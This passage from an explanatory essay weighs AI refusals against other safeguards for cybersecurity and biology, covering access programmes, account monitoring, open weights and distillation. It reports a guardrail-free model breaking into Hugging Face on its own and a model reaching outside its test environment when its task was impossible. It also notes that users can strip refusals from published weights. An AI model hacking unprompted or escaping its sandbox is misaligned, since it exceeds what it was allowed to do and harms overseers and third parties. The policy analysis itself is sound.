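The existing evidence gives the conjecture little support. According to Bianco, OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails from the model that broke into Hugging Face. Active refusals therefore can't easily explain the year's best-known case of an AI system hacking by itself, though earlier training might still have affected the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious computer tasks about as often as Mythos 5 but is significantly less likely to reach outside its test environment when its task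 is impossible. Developers can apparently reduce at least some misbehaviour without reducing refusals.

Campos's best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end an agent's run, and should help companies defend themselves. In biology, he would keep the classifiers but drop the trained refusals. He accepts that removing the cybersecurity safeguards would give unskilled attackers more access to hacking tools, and says such a decision needs experiments first.

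### The case for keeping refusals

Access programmes need some kind of refusal by default, because nobody would submit to a background check for answers that everyone already gets. Campos's plan would keep this default in biology, where classifiers would refuse requests, but would mostly remove it for hacking, leaving little reason to verify anyone.

Refusals also help the company monitor accounts. An innocent user who gets a refusal may reword her request once or go elsewhere, while someone who disguises the same request fifteen times gives the company evidence it wouldn't have if the model had answered.

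Refusals also stop some people outright, probably the least skilled ones. When content is harmful whoever asks for it, refusing does legitimate users no harm, and even Campos's argument is mainly about hacking and biology. For exploits, the benefit has to be weighed against the delays Bianco describes, which verified access can shorten but not eliminate.

### After a developer publishes the weights

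Most of these remedies depend on a company running the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove refusal training and bypass classifiers, though Bianco says attackers mostly don't bother to remove the training because some open models barely refuse. A developer could verify the people who download the model, but any of them could pass on a copy. There is also no account monitoring unless the user rents the model from a hosting company that monitors its accounts.

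Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent this. Anthropic warns that a company that distils one of its models could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic has made one common method of distillation harder.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model still offers some protection after the model is published, until somebody teaches it the missing subject. Email filters and software patches work as well as they did before publication. An access programme for a closed model can therefore give defenders time to patch flaws before attackers get an open equivalent, but it helps only with the flaws they patch in that time.
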